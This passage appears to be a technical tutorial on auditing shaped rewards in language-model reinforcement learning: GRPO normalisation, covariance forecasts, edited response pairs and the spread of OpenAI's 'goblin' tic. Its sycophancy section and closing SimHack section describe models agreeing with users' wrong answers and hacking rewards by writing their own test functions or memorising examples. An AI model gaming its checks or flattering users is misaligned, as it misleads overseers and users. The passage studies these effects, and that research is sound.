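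(b − 0.25b) / 0.433b = 1.73 for the two with the trait, and −0.25b / 0.433b = −0.58 for the other six

The bonus cancels, so the advantages are the same whether b is 0.01, 0.1 or 10. Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G gives advantages of 1.62 and −0.54, which also don't depend on b.

Now suppose four of the eight answers are right and four are wrong, and one response in each group of four shows the trait. The standard deviation is then close to 0.5 and comes almost entirely from correctness. The table gives the extra advantage a response gets for showing the trait, compared with an equally correct response without it.

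| Bonus | Four right, four wrong | All eight right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.31 |

With a bonus of 0.01, one group in which all eight answers are right reinforces the trait about as strongly as 115 groups that mix right and wrong answers. The covariance between the trait and the raw reward is the same in both kinds of group, so an audit of the raw scores would miss this difference. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the effect in mixed groups. When two rewards are added and then normalised together, the one with the higher variance dominates, and the other loses weight in proportion to its smaller spread.

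The puzzle's difficulty determines how often all the answers in a group tie on correctness. If the model solves a puzzle half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will be all correct or all wrong. If it solves the puzzle 95% of the time, two thirds of the groups will be all correct. An average taken over the starting policy's groups can therefore understate the pressure later in training.

A judge's scores are noisier than a fixed bonus. In a group where correctness is tied, the covariance between the trait and the advantage equals the correlation between the trait and the shaping term, multiplied by √(p(1−p)). Noise in the judge's scores weakens that correlation, but giving the scores less weight doesn't. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also gives the noise more influence. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving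 out this division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was a noisy learned score, and made little difference when the reward was a right-or-wrong mark in mathematics.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the cancellation matters in practice. Yu Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. The agents earned 10 points for success and nothing for failure, plus a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, rewards differed only because of this prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward produced advantages of similar size, and in all three runs the success rate ended at 1% or below. The agents had settled into situations that they could predict perfectly.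 When Wang kept the weight at 0.1 and removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate was 52%, about the same as the 50% for agents without the prediction reward. If Wang had been studying whether agents learn to predict their surroundings, the prediction reward would have largely determined the result.

The comparison rests mostly on single runs. The code computed the standard deviation over every step of every attempt in the group, up to 200 values, which allows much larger advantages than a group of four whole responses would. According to Wang's proposition, the cancellation holds only while the shaping term accounts for most of the spread in the group. Programs also usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In these experiments the constant was one millionth, so a bonus in the group of eight right answers would have to fall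 to about two millionths before its effect halved.

### Auditing the reward that training uses

The result also depends on how the method processes the reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that Dr.GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 omit the division by the standard deviation. In the group of eight right answers, a bonus of 0.01 then gives advantages of 0.0075 and −0.0025, which scale with the size of the bonus. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the raw size of the bonus cancels in every group, including the mixed ones. Only a weight applied after the normalisation can then limit the bonus's influence. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, standard GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

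Liu and colleagues also discuss a safeguard in which a response receives the easier reward only if it scores well enough on the harder one. If the puzzle team gave the thoroughness score only to right answers, the judge would have no influence in groups where every answer is wrong, but as much influence as before in groups where every answer is right.

The team therefore has to audit the total reward after all its processing. It can sample responses in groups the same size as in training, run them through the training code's reward and advantage functions, and compute the within-prompt covariance between self-correction and the advantage. It then repeats the calculation without the thoroughness score, and the difference between the two covariances is the forecast of what the term adds. The team can't get this figure from the thoroughness score alone, because the term also changes the standard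 deviation by which GRPO divides the point for correctness.

Processing can also remove an incentive present in the raw scores. If the code capped the total reward at 1, every right answer would receive exactly 1, regardless of its thoroughness score. The judge could then reward self-correction only in wrong answers, even if it gave a much higher thoroughness score to every response that contained a check.

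## Scoring held-out examples of the trait

The puzzle team can estimate the covariances before training by sampling, labeling and scoring a few thousand responses. Wang and colleagues describe how to do this in an appendix. Their method compares two reward models, but it also works for a shaping term if the team treats correctness alone as the old reward and the total reward as the new one.

### The procedure

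The team draws about 16 responses from the starting policy for each of a few hundred puzzles like those planned for training. The prompt format, temperature and length limit should match those of the planned run. Wang and colleagues at first sampled without the chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message, and had to discard those measurements. One early set of measurements overstated how much the reward model valued certain features by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

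The trait detector then labels each response. Human labellers should not see the scores, because a high score could sway them on a borderline case. The judge that grades thoroughness should not also serve as the detector. If it misclassified an ordinary step as a check, it might both flag the response and raise its grade, and the audit would find a correlation caused by that error.

Next the team runs the training code's reward function on every response and records the correctness point, the thoroughness score and the processed total separately. For each puzzle and each of these scores, it computes

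C = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(rᵢ − r̄) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of responses to the puzzle, gᵢ is 1 if response i shows the trait and 0 if not, rᵢ is its score, and the bars mark averages for that puzzle. If 2 of 16 responses contain a self-correction and the judge gives those two a thoroughness score of 0.8 and the others 0.4, C is 0.047. Multiplying by the weight of 0.2 gives 0.009. If none of the 16 contains a self-correction, C is zero. The team averages C over all the puzzles, including those where C is zero. For GRPO, it repeats the calculation with advantages in place of scores, splitting the 16 responses into two groups of eight.

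The team also computes the reward gap for each puzzle whose sample includes responses both with and without the trait.

Responses to the same puzzle resemble one another, so 4,800 responses to 300 puzzles carry less information than 4,800 independent ones. To account for this, the team can bootstrap over puzzles: it draws 300 puzzles at random with replacement from its 300, keeps all 16 responses to each, and recomputes the average covariance. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval for the average covariance. For some of their forecasts, Wang and colleagues counted a predicted direction only if such an interval excluded zero.

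To forecast the size of the change as well as its direction, the puzzle team would need a coefficient for each trait, fitted to an earlier change of reward in the same training set-up, but it has no earlier change to use. Wang and colleagues also recommend repeating the measurement at a checkpoint, because the covariance can grow, shrink or change sign as the policy changes. Sampling, scoring and training the reward models took them under 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,950 for the paper's reinforcement learning runs.

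### Why the examples must be new to the shaping term

Developers often adjust a judge's prompt on a small set of transcripts until the grades look sensible. The puzzle team, for example, might see the judge over-reward "wait" in 50 transcripts and reword the prompt until the preference disappears. Scoring the same 50 transcripts again would show no preference, because the team chose the prompt that removed it there. The judge might still reward "hold on", or "wait" in a different puzzle.

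A learned reward model has the same problem on a larger scale, because training fits its scores to particular pairs of responses. It may also have learned what a good answer to a particular prompt looks like, so the held-out examples should use new prompts, not just new responses to old ones. Wang and colleagues built the edited pairs for their reward models from those models' training prompts, so none of the models saw the prompts used in the evaluation.

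### How many responses are enough

A puzzle contributes to the estimate only if its sample contains responses both with and without the trait. If each response shows the trait with probability p, the chance that 16 responses include both kinds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

The table applies this to 300 puzzles.

| Trait rate | Expected responses with the trait, of 4,800 | Expected puzzles with both kinds, of 300 |
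|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 244 |
| 4% | 192 | 144 |
| 1% | 48 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 5 |

At a rate of 0.1%, the result would rest on about five responses, and an interval computed from them would not be very reliable. The figures in the table also hold only if the trait is equally common on every puzzle. If self-correction occurred in 40% of responses on a tenth of the puzzles and never on the rest, the overall rate would still be 4%, but only about 30 puzzles would have responses both with and without it.

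How many responses the team needs also depends on which part of the reward it wants to measure. In the earlier example, self-correcting responses were right 45% of the time and the others 40%, and the judge scored them 0.8 and 0.4. If those figures are averages over all the puzzles and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 192 self-correcting responses are enough to estimate the gap of 0.4 to within about 0.03, so the judge clearly prefers self-correction. Right-or-wrong marks vary much more, with a standard deviation near 0.5. The same number of responses therefore gives the difference of 5 percentage points a margin of about 7 points either way, so the interval includes zero. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take more than five times as many responses.

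So the team can quickly establish that the judge favours self-correction, but not what share of the total incentive comes from the judge. That share depends on how much correctness contributes, which is still uncertain after 4,800 responses.

### When the gap and the covariance disagree

The covariance weights each puzzle's reward gap by p(1 − p), where p is the trait's rate on that puzzle. The average covariance and the average gap can therefore have opposite signs, and the covariance is the one to use for a forecast. Suppose half the puzzles have a trait rate of 5% and a gap of +0.10, and the other half have a trait rate of 50% and a gap of −0.04. The average gap is +0.03, which suggests that the trait will become more common. But the covariances are 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.005 and 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.04) = −0.010, so on average the first step of training makes the trait rarer.

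Detector errors also affect the two statistics differently. Suppose a detector finds 90% of self-corrections but also flags 5% of the responses without one. If 4% of responses contain a self-correction, fewer than half of the flagged responses do, and the judge's gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.17 even if the errors are unrelated to the scores. The covariance keeps 85% of its value. A small gap for a rare trait may therefore be due more to detector errors than to the reward.

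Pooling puzzles can give misleading results about the judge and about correctness at the same time. The next table adds correctness to the earlier example, where the model corrects itself in 10% of its responses to the easy puzzle and 50% of its responses to the hard one.

| | Easy puzzle | Hard puzzle | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, with self-correction | 95% | 35% | 45% |
| Right answers, without | 85% | 25% | 64% |
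| Thoroughness, with self-correction | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Thoroughness, without | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 |

On each puzzle, self-correcting responses are right 10 points more often than other responses and the judge scores both the same, so the whole incentive to self-correct comes from correctness. In the pooled column, self-correction appears to lower accuracy by 19 points and raise the judge's score. A team that pooled its data would wrongly conclude that the judge's scores had built the finding into the reward.

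### Length

Self-correcting responses are usually longer, and a judge may simply be rewarding length. Comparing responses to the same puzzle doesn't remove this problem. If the thoroughness score were a constant a times the number of tokens L, then

Cov(g, r) = a · Cov(g, L)

The covariance would be positive even though the judge paid no attention to checks. It would still be the right number for a forecast, because training reinforces whole responses, so making long responses more likely also makes the checks in them more likely. Rewarding self-correction indirectly through length would undermine the claim that it came from the puzzles as much as rewarding it directly would.

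If the reward favors length rather than self-correction itself, a model's responses can later grow longer in other ways, as Ye and colleagues saw when their models began repeating themselves. The reward then no longer supports self-correction in particular. A penalty on length might counter this preference, but removing "checks its work" from the judge's prompt would not.

To roughly separate the effect of length from that of self-correction, we can measure how the score rises with length among responses without self-correction. If the thoroughness score rises by 0.1 per 100 extra tokens, and self-correcting responses to the same puzzle are 150 tokens longer, length could explain 0.15 of the 0.4 gap. This estimate assumes that tokens spent on checking raise the judge's score as much as any other tokens. Editing the responses is a more direct test.

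### Building examples by hand

Designers can also write down two cases and check which one gets the higher reward. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars, comparing an imagined drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one where the car stays parked. Of the ten papers they examined closely, nine gave enough detail to calculate the total reward for both cases. Seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

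Knox and colleagues then calculated how many kilometres per collision each function would require before it ranked driving above staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. Still, they found a serious fault in most of these functions without any training, using only arithmetic on two imagined drives. The puzzle team can similarly score a correct answer with a needless check and the same answer without it. If the version with the check scores higher, the reward favours needless checks.

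Learned reward functions need the same kind of test, but the model has to be run to get its scores. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained one on a small grid world in which an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block. They suspected that it had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible. To check, they fed it a scene with no goal, and it returned nearly 1. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, it returned nearly 0. Yet agents trained on this faulty function did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a world with two goals. An edited example can show what a reward function responds to, but it isn't enough to show that training will change as a result.

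### Traits too rare to sample

Constructed examples are necessary when the trait is rare. As Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench*, collecting one natural example by sampling takes an average of 1/p responses, where p is the probability that a response shows the trait. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, so that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 500 times per prompt.

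Asking the model to show the trait takes far fewer resources. Xun and colleagues tried to produce rare behaviours with prompts and with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations. Both methods found examples quickly, but these were far from the model's natural ones, and more compute hardly helped. Fine-tuning on natural examples came closer but required collecting those examples first. If the puzzle team told the model to check its work, the responses would contain plenty of checks but might also be longer, more formal or more cautious than usual, and any of these differences could affect their scores.

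Editing an existing response keeps more of it fixed. The counterfactual score difference is the change in score when an editor removes the trait and leaves the rest alone. Wang and colleagues measured it for formatting, using rules that deleted only the markup of headers or lists. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations on average, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum, so much of the reward for formatting remained as long as some formatting did. The same could happen with a puzzle response that contains three checks, so the team should remove all three together as well as one at a time.

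Deleting a check also shortens the response. Wang and colleagues separately measured the effect of deleting a random sentence that contained none of the features under study, and the puzzle team can use such deletions, matched for length, as a baseline. Corrections that changed the answer are harder to edit out, because cutting the passage leaves a solution that contradicts itself. The editor would have to rewrite the earlier steps so that they were right from the start. Because the final answer stays the same in every pair, the edits measure only the judge's preference. The team has to use natural samples to measure any effect of checking on accuracy.

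### Rewriting twice

Rules can delete a header, but most traits need a language model as the editor, and language models tidy up other things as they go. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel much of this. The method rewrites a response to remove the trait, then rewrites the result to put the trait back, and compares the two rewritten versions:

δ = R(trait removed, then restored) − R(trait removed)

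R is the score. Both versions of a response have been through the editor, so the editor's habitual changes affect both scores. If a response starts without the trait, the method adds the trait and then removes it.

Reber and colleagues tested film reviews for a trait that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that start with one. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, adding more typos increased the error both in the single-rewrite estimate and in a plain comparison of reviews with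 and without an initial vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The cancellation assumes that the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that they add the same amount to the score with and without the trait. Self-correction could violate the first assumption. An editor asked to insert a check might also fix an arithmetic error that it would have left alone if asked to remove a check. The team can look for this by comparing the final answers before and after each rewrite.

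Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several leading reward models. The estimated effects of length were much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested, and they conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That conclusion covers only what the reward model responds to. If long responses score higher because they are also more helpful, training will still lengthen them. Reber and colleagues say it is not completely clear how their measure relates to the behaviour of a model trained on the reward.

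Results from edits and natural samples can therefore differ without either being wrong. If the covariance is positive but editing has no effect on the score, the trait accompanies something else that the term rewards. Editing can also raise the score when the covariance is not positive. For example, if the model mostly checks its work when it is struggling, self-correcting responses may score no better than others, even though adding a check to any given response would raise its score. Training would not favour self-correction at first, but it could start to once the model had learned to add checks to good solutions. For the first steps of training, the team should rely on the covariance, which also gave Wang and colleagues the better forecasts.

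A single edited pair is weak evidence because a reward model's preference can depend on wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes paraphrases that keep the meaning of two responses but reverse which one a reward model scores higher. The method searched for such paraphrases, so the result doesn't show that they are common. The team can guard against these reversals by using many puzzles and several wordings of the check. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sampled 500 instances for each bias it tested and controlled for length except when testing for length bias.

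*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models acting as judges chose the second of two answers significantly more often when phrases like "wait, let me think about it" were inserted between them. This gives the puzzle team a reason to suspect its judge, although a judge that grades one response at a time may react differently.

### OpenAI's goblins

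OpenAI made the same kind of comparison on a commercial model, after the trait had spread. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company investigated the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

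The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times higher than elsewhere. The concentration alone did not show that the reward was responsible, because the Nerdy setting included an instruction to use language playfully, which could have produced some of the mentions without any training.

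OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher, which it did in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the comparison was made within tasks, differences between tasks cannot explain the gap.

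OpenAI does not report the size of the gap or the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset had been equally likely to come out positive or negative, independently of the others, 16 or more would have been positive about 1.3% of the time. A comparison with other playful words would have helped to show whether the reward was higher for creatures in particular or for whimsical writing in general, though either pattern would be enough to predict the spread of goblins.

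The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet creature mentions without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and adds that reusing rewarded outputs as fine-tuning data can reinforce such a habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention them. The fine-tuning data could plausibly have passed the habit to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not report a training run without those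 data that would show how much they contributed.

An audit before training could have used the same comparison, but it would have needed examples of the trait. If a word occurs in 1 of 10,000 responses, a sample of 4,800 will probably contain none. Sampling with the Nerdy instruction, the only condition in which the reward applied, would have found more. Edited pairs would have taken even less work. An editor could have replaced "a little goblin in the code" with "a little glitch in the code" in a few hundred responses, and the Nerdy reward could have scored both versions in minutes.

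These checks all depend on someone thinking to test for goblins. Nobody had a reason to before the word became noticeable, but OpenAI had it on a list from November, and testing the personality rewards against that list might have found the cause months earlier. Without a list, a team can compute the within-prompt covariance between the reward and every word the model uses. With 20,000 words, about 1,000 would pass a 5% test by chance, so the team would need to pick candidates from half of the prompts and test them on the other half. Even then, it would miss words too rare to appear in both halves. *BiasScope* (2026) works towards automatically detecting biases in model judges, but the biases it lists for one Llama model, such as confirmation bias and hindsight bias, are much broader than a preference for one word. The puzzle team has an easier task because it chose its trait before training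 and knows what to score.

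## How well scores taken before training forecast the result

The covariance between a trait and the reward gives the direction of the first training step, but it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly this happens. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing a reward model in known ways, forecasting the effects, and running the training 54 times.

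### Planting known changes in a reward

Wang and colleagues' policy was a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that answered general user requests. They first trained it against a reward model for 600 steps in six separate runs, producing six parent policies. By then, an average response contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. A closing summary appeared in 39% of responses and a list of links or references in 3%. They then edited the reward model, trained each parent for another 200 steps, and measured how these four features and response length changed.

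To make the reward model value headers more, they took responses with headers, deleted only the markup, and retrained the model on pairs of the original and the edited copy. Each pair had a label stating how strongly the model should prefer the original. If the old reward model scored the original higher by Δ, the label was

σ(Δ + δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability of preference. The planted change, δ, teaches the model to value headers more if it is positive and less if it is negative.

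Retraining could also change a reward model in ways unrelated to headers. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a placebo on the same 5,997 pairs with δ set to zero for every pair, so it learned to reproduce the original model's preferences. They compared every edited model with this placebo. An earlier version was not neutral, leaving 30% to 42% of responses at the length limit after 50 steps, so they changed the recipe. Under the final version, responses averaged 489 tokens after 50 steps, compared with 487 under the original reward model.

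Four features, each set high or low, give 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues used a fractional factorial design made up of the eight combinations in which an even number of features are high. Each feature is high in four of these edits and low in the other four, and the remaining features are evenly balanced within each set of four. The difference between the two sets' averages therefore isolates that feature's effect with half the runs. However, the design cannot distinguish some joint effects. For example, an extra effect of raising headers and list markers together looks the same as an extra effect of raising summaries and link lists together. Eight edits and one placebo for each of six parents make 54 runs.

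Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every parent and computed two forecasts. The first was the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. The second combined the counterfactual score differences (how much more or less the edited model's score fell when they deleted a feature) with how the features vary together.

### Directions, sizes and length

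Responses kept growing under two of the eight edits, both of which raised the value of summaries and lowered that of headers. By step 200, 48% and 30% of responses under these edits were at the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. The analysis plan excluded any edit with more than 10% of responses at the limit, which left six edits.

Six edits and four features give 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of them, the covariance had the same sign at all six parents, and in all 20 the policy moved in the forecast direction. Counterfactual score differences also forecast all 20 correctly, so the result favours neither method. Many of the directions were also easy to guess. For example, most people would expect a model to write more headers after its reward for headers went up.

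The two methods differ in how well they forecast the sizes of the changes. The table gives the share of the change by the end of training that each forecast explained. A forecast of no change would score zero.

| Feature | Covariance | Counterfactual score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Length accounts for the gap. An editor can't change a response's length while leaving everything else the same, as they can when deleting a header, so the counterfactual forecast can predict length only through the features on its list. But the retrained reward models had also changed how they scored long responses. The covariance uses scores of whole responses, so it includes such side effects even if no one has listed them. With all four features at the low setting, the counterfactual method forecast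 that length would fall by 0.47 standard deviations, while the covariance forecast a rise of 0.62. The actual rise was 1.28.

Excluding the two runaway edits did not help the covariance forecast. With all eight edits included, the covariance forecast explained 83% of the change, while the counterfactual forecast explained only 15%.

The 82% figure also makes the forecast look better than it was in another way. Wang and colleagues fixed the covariances in advance, but they fitted one multiplier per feature after seeing the runs. The test therefore shows that the covariance predicts which edits change a feature most, but not that it predicts the size of the change before any runs. Except for link lists, the fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49, whereas the formula for the optimal policy gives 1/β = 200. A team that divided the covariance by β would have forecast changes about four times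 too large for those features. The multiplier for link lists, which only 3% of responses had at the start, was 3.9. Self-correction in the puzzle experiment starts at 4%, so a multiplier borrowed from a common trait could be badly wrong for it.

Replacing the reward model altogether gave a stricter test. Wang and colleagues switched three of the parents to each of three better reward models and kept the multipliers from the earlier runs. The covariance explained 66% of the change and correctly predicted all seven stable directions. Formatting and length rose under all three new models, so the directions were easier to predict than in the factorial runs, where the edits pushed them both up and down. With one of the new models, the policy added about three and a half times as many headers as predicted.

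Most of these runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt but does not divide by their spread. The puzzle team uses GRPO, which does. In a repeat of the factorial runs with GRPO on three parents, the covariance with the normalised reward correctly predicted all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the change, while counterfactual differences explained 55%.

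### How long the forecast lasts

Besides single features, Wang and colleagues also forecast how much the original reward model overrates responses overall. They had two stronger reward models score every response and averaged the two scores into a "gold" score. They call the original model's score minus the gold score "rent". They always measured rent with the original model, even when a policy was training against an edited one, so that runs could be compared. Replacing the trait with rent in the covariance gives a forecast of whether an edit will make the overrating worse.

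| Features at the high setting | Forecast (covariance) | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, summaries | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers, link lists | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers, list markers | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| None | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| List markers, link lists | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

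Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits correctly except for swapping the top two. This gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings would do at least as well. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edit in the last row, for example, was forecast to reduce rent most, and at first it did, but it ended with the largest increase.

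A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking at step 25 was also nearly the opposite of the ranking at step 200. Any team that tries to save money by comparing rewards over a few dozen steps could be misled in the same way.

The reversal happened again under GRPO, where the correlation went from 0.89 to −0.83. It did not happen with the three real upgrades, which kept their order to step 200. The forecasts for individual features also held for all 200 steps. Rent is harder to forecast because it depends on everything the original reward model overrates, and most of its late rise came from outside the five features that Wang and colleagues measured.

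They looked for the cause after seeing the results. Rent rose most where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, and it moved furthest when the edit lowered the value of headers. In those runs, headers fell by two to three times the forecast amount. A follow-up with 27 new runs supported only part of this explanation. The policy again moved further after a cut in the value of formatting than after an equal increase, but the gold score did not fall in step with the distance.

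In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues also measured how the incentive changes during training. At step 400, they drew fresh responses from the trained policies and recomputed the covariance between formatting and the planted change in reward. With β at 0.02, when the planted change raised the value of formatting, the covariance had fallen to 68% of its starting value, about the same as in policies trained on the placebo. When the planted change lowered that value, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With β at 0.005, which lets the policy move further, the covariance after the cut had changed sign at all three parents, so the reward model built to value formatting less now favoured formatted responses, relative to the placebo. They say they do not know why.

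The puzzle team would probably need to repeat the measurement at more than one checkpoint. These experiments lasted 200 to 400 steps, while DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps. Nobody has shown that a covariance measured at the start of such a long run still holds at the end.

### Sycophancy

Many traits that researchers care about depend on meaning, so a program can't count them the way it counts headers. Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on one such trait, sycophancy. In their prompts, the user either adds a wrong guess to a factual question ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer to one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion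 parameters, then scored the responses.

The reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts, but gave agreeing responses the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of them. This share was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no better on this measure. The share alone is not enough to predict whether training would make a model more sycophantic overall, because that depends on the size of the score gap on each prompt and how often the starting policy already agrees with the user there.

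Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to ordinary responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. Some agreement was expected because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the gap was measured on responses written to order, and it still predicted how selection would change sycophancy in another model's uninstructed responses, which is encouraging for teams whose trait is too rare to sample. However, the two instructions may have changed the tone or length of the responses as well as their agreement, which could have affected the gap. Shapira and colleagues did not control for either.

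Their evidence from actual training is more limited. They compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterward. A single pair of models can show that sycophancy rose, but it provides little evidence of how accurately the reward gap forecasts the rise.

### Previewing the whole policy

Each trait needs its own covariance calculation. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) instead approximates the entire trained policy by combining policies already trained on other rewards.

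The method uses the same formula for the optimal policy as before, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). If r is a weighted sum of two rewards, this factor is the product of a factor for each reward. So if π₁ and π₂ are the optimal policies for the two rewards taken separately, the optimal policy for the sum is

log π\* = log π₀ + α₁ · log(π₁/π₀) + α₂ · log(π₂/π₀) + constant

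where α₁ and α₂ are the weights of the two rewards. In practice, the method applies this rule to each next token, which is only an approximation. The puzzle team could train one policy on correctness and another on the thoroughness score, combine them with weights 1 and 0.2, and run its trait detector on the responses. That takes two training runs to preview one, but the same two policies can then preview any other weight.

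One of the experiments is close to the puzzle reward. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one small model on the correctness of its mathematics answers and another on response length, then predicted the accuracy and average response length of three models trained on both rewards. The predictions were within 1.3 percentage points for accuracy and 15 tokens for length. The best single model could be off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

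A preview can also match the target's reward while behaving differently. When Hamidieh and colleagues built previews from models trained with DPO, an offline method that uses fixed pairs of responses, the previews came close to the target's reward. But their distribution over responses was closer to the target policy than the untrained model's was in only 13 of 32 cases. With models trained by GRPO, it was closer in all 32. Behaviour matters more than reward in a study of a trait, so a matching reward is not enough to show that a preview is good.

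When a new reward is not a sum of the old ones, the method first checks how well the existing policies can account for it on held-out samples. Of the 23 predictions that passed this check, 3 failed badly, meaning that they neither recovered half of the gain in reward nor came closer to the target than the untrained model. Of the 27 that did not pass, 15 failed badly.

Hamidieh and colleagues write that "the most useful preview is of effects the reward does not measure", but they acknowledge that they have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects. In the mathematics experiment, the reward measured both accuracy and length. The puzzle reward does not include self-correction, so previewing self-correction would go beyond what they tested.

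### When the starting policy is not enough

A team can know the direction of a change without knowing when it will come. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their models solved programming problems and earned 3 points for passing the real tests or for exploiting a loophole, plus half a point if the code compiled. The loophole in one version was that the model could write its own test function, and in the other that it could pass by memorising the few examples shown in the prompt. They recorded 325 runs and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses hacked.

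How often the starting policy hacked did not determine when hacking set in during training. A policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach the halfway mark than one that hardly hacked. The same starting policy reached it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, and the timing differed even between repeated runs of the same recipe.

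The way GRPO compares responses may be one reason. A successful hack earns the same 3 points as an honest solution, so it gains an advantage only over failed attempts. The incentive to hack therefore depends on how many of the competing responses are correct, which changes during training. Deng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why hacking came early when the easiest problems came first. The hard problems were left until late in training, when few honest solutions competed with the hacks.

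Chance also affects when hacking starts. If 1 response in 1,000 is a hack, a training step with 256 responses will contain none about 77% of the time, and a step with 1,024 responses will contain none 36% of the time. Deng and colleagues found that more responses per problem could make hacking start earlier. A covariance averages over this chance variation, so it cannot predict when a particular run will first produce the behaviour.

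SimHack, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, tries to predict when a model will start hacking its reward. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities for all the problems, using rules fitted to earlier runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking under eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, predicting five real runs of each recipe from five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

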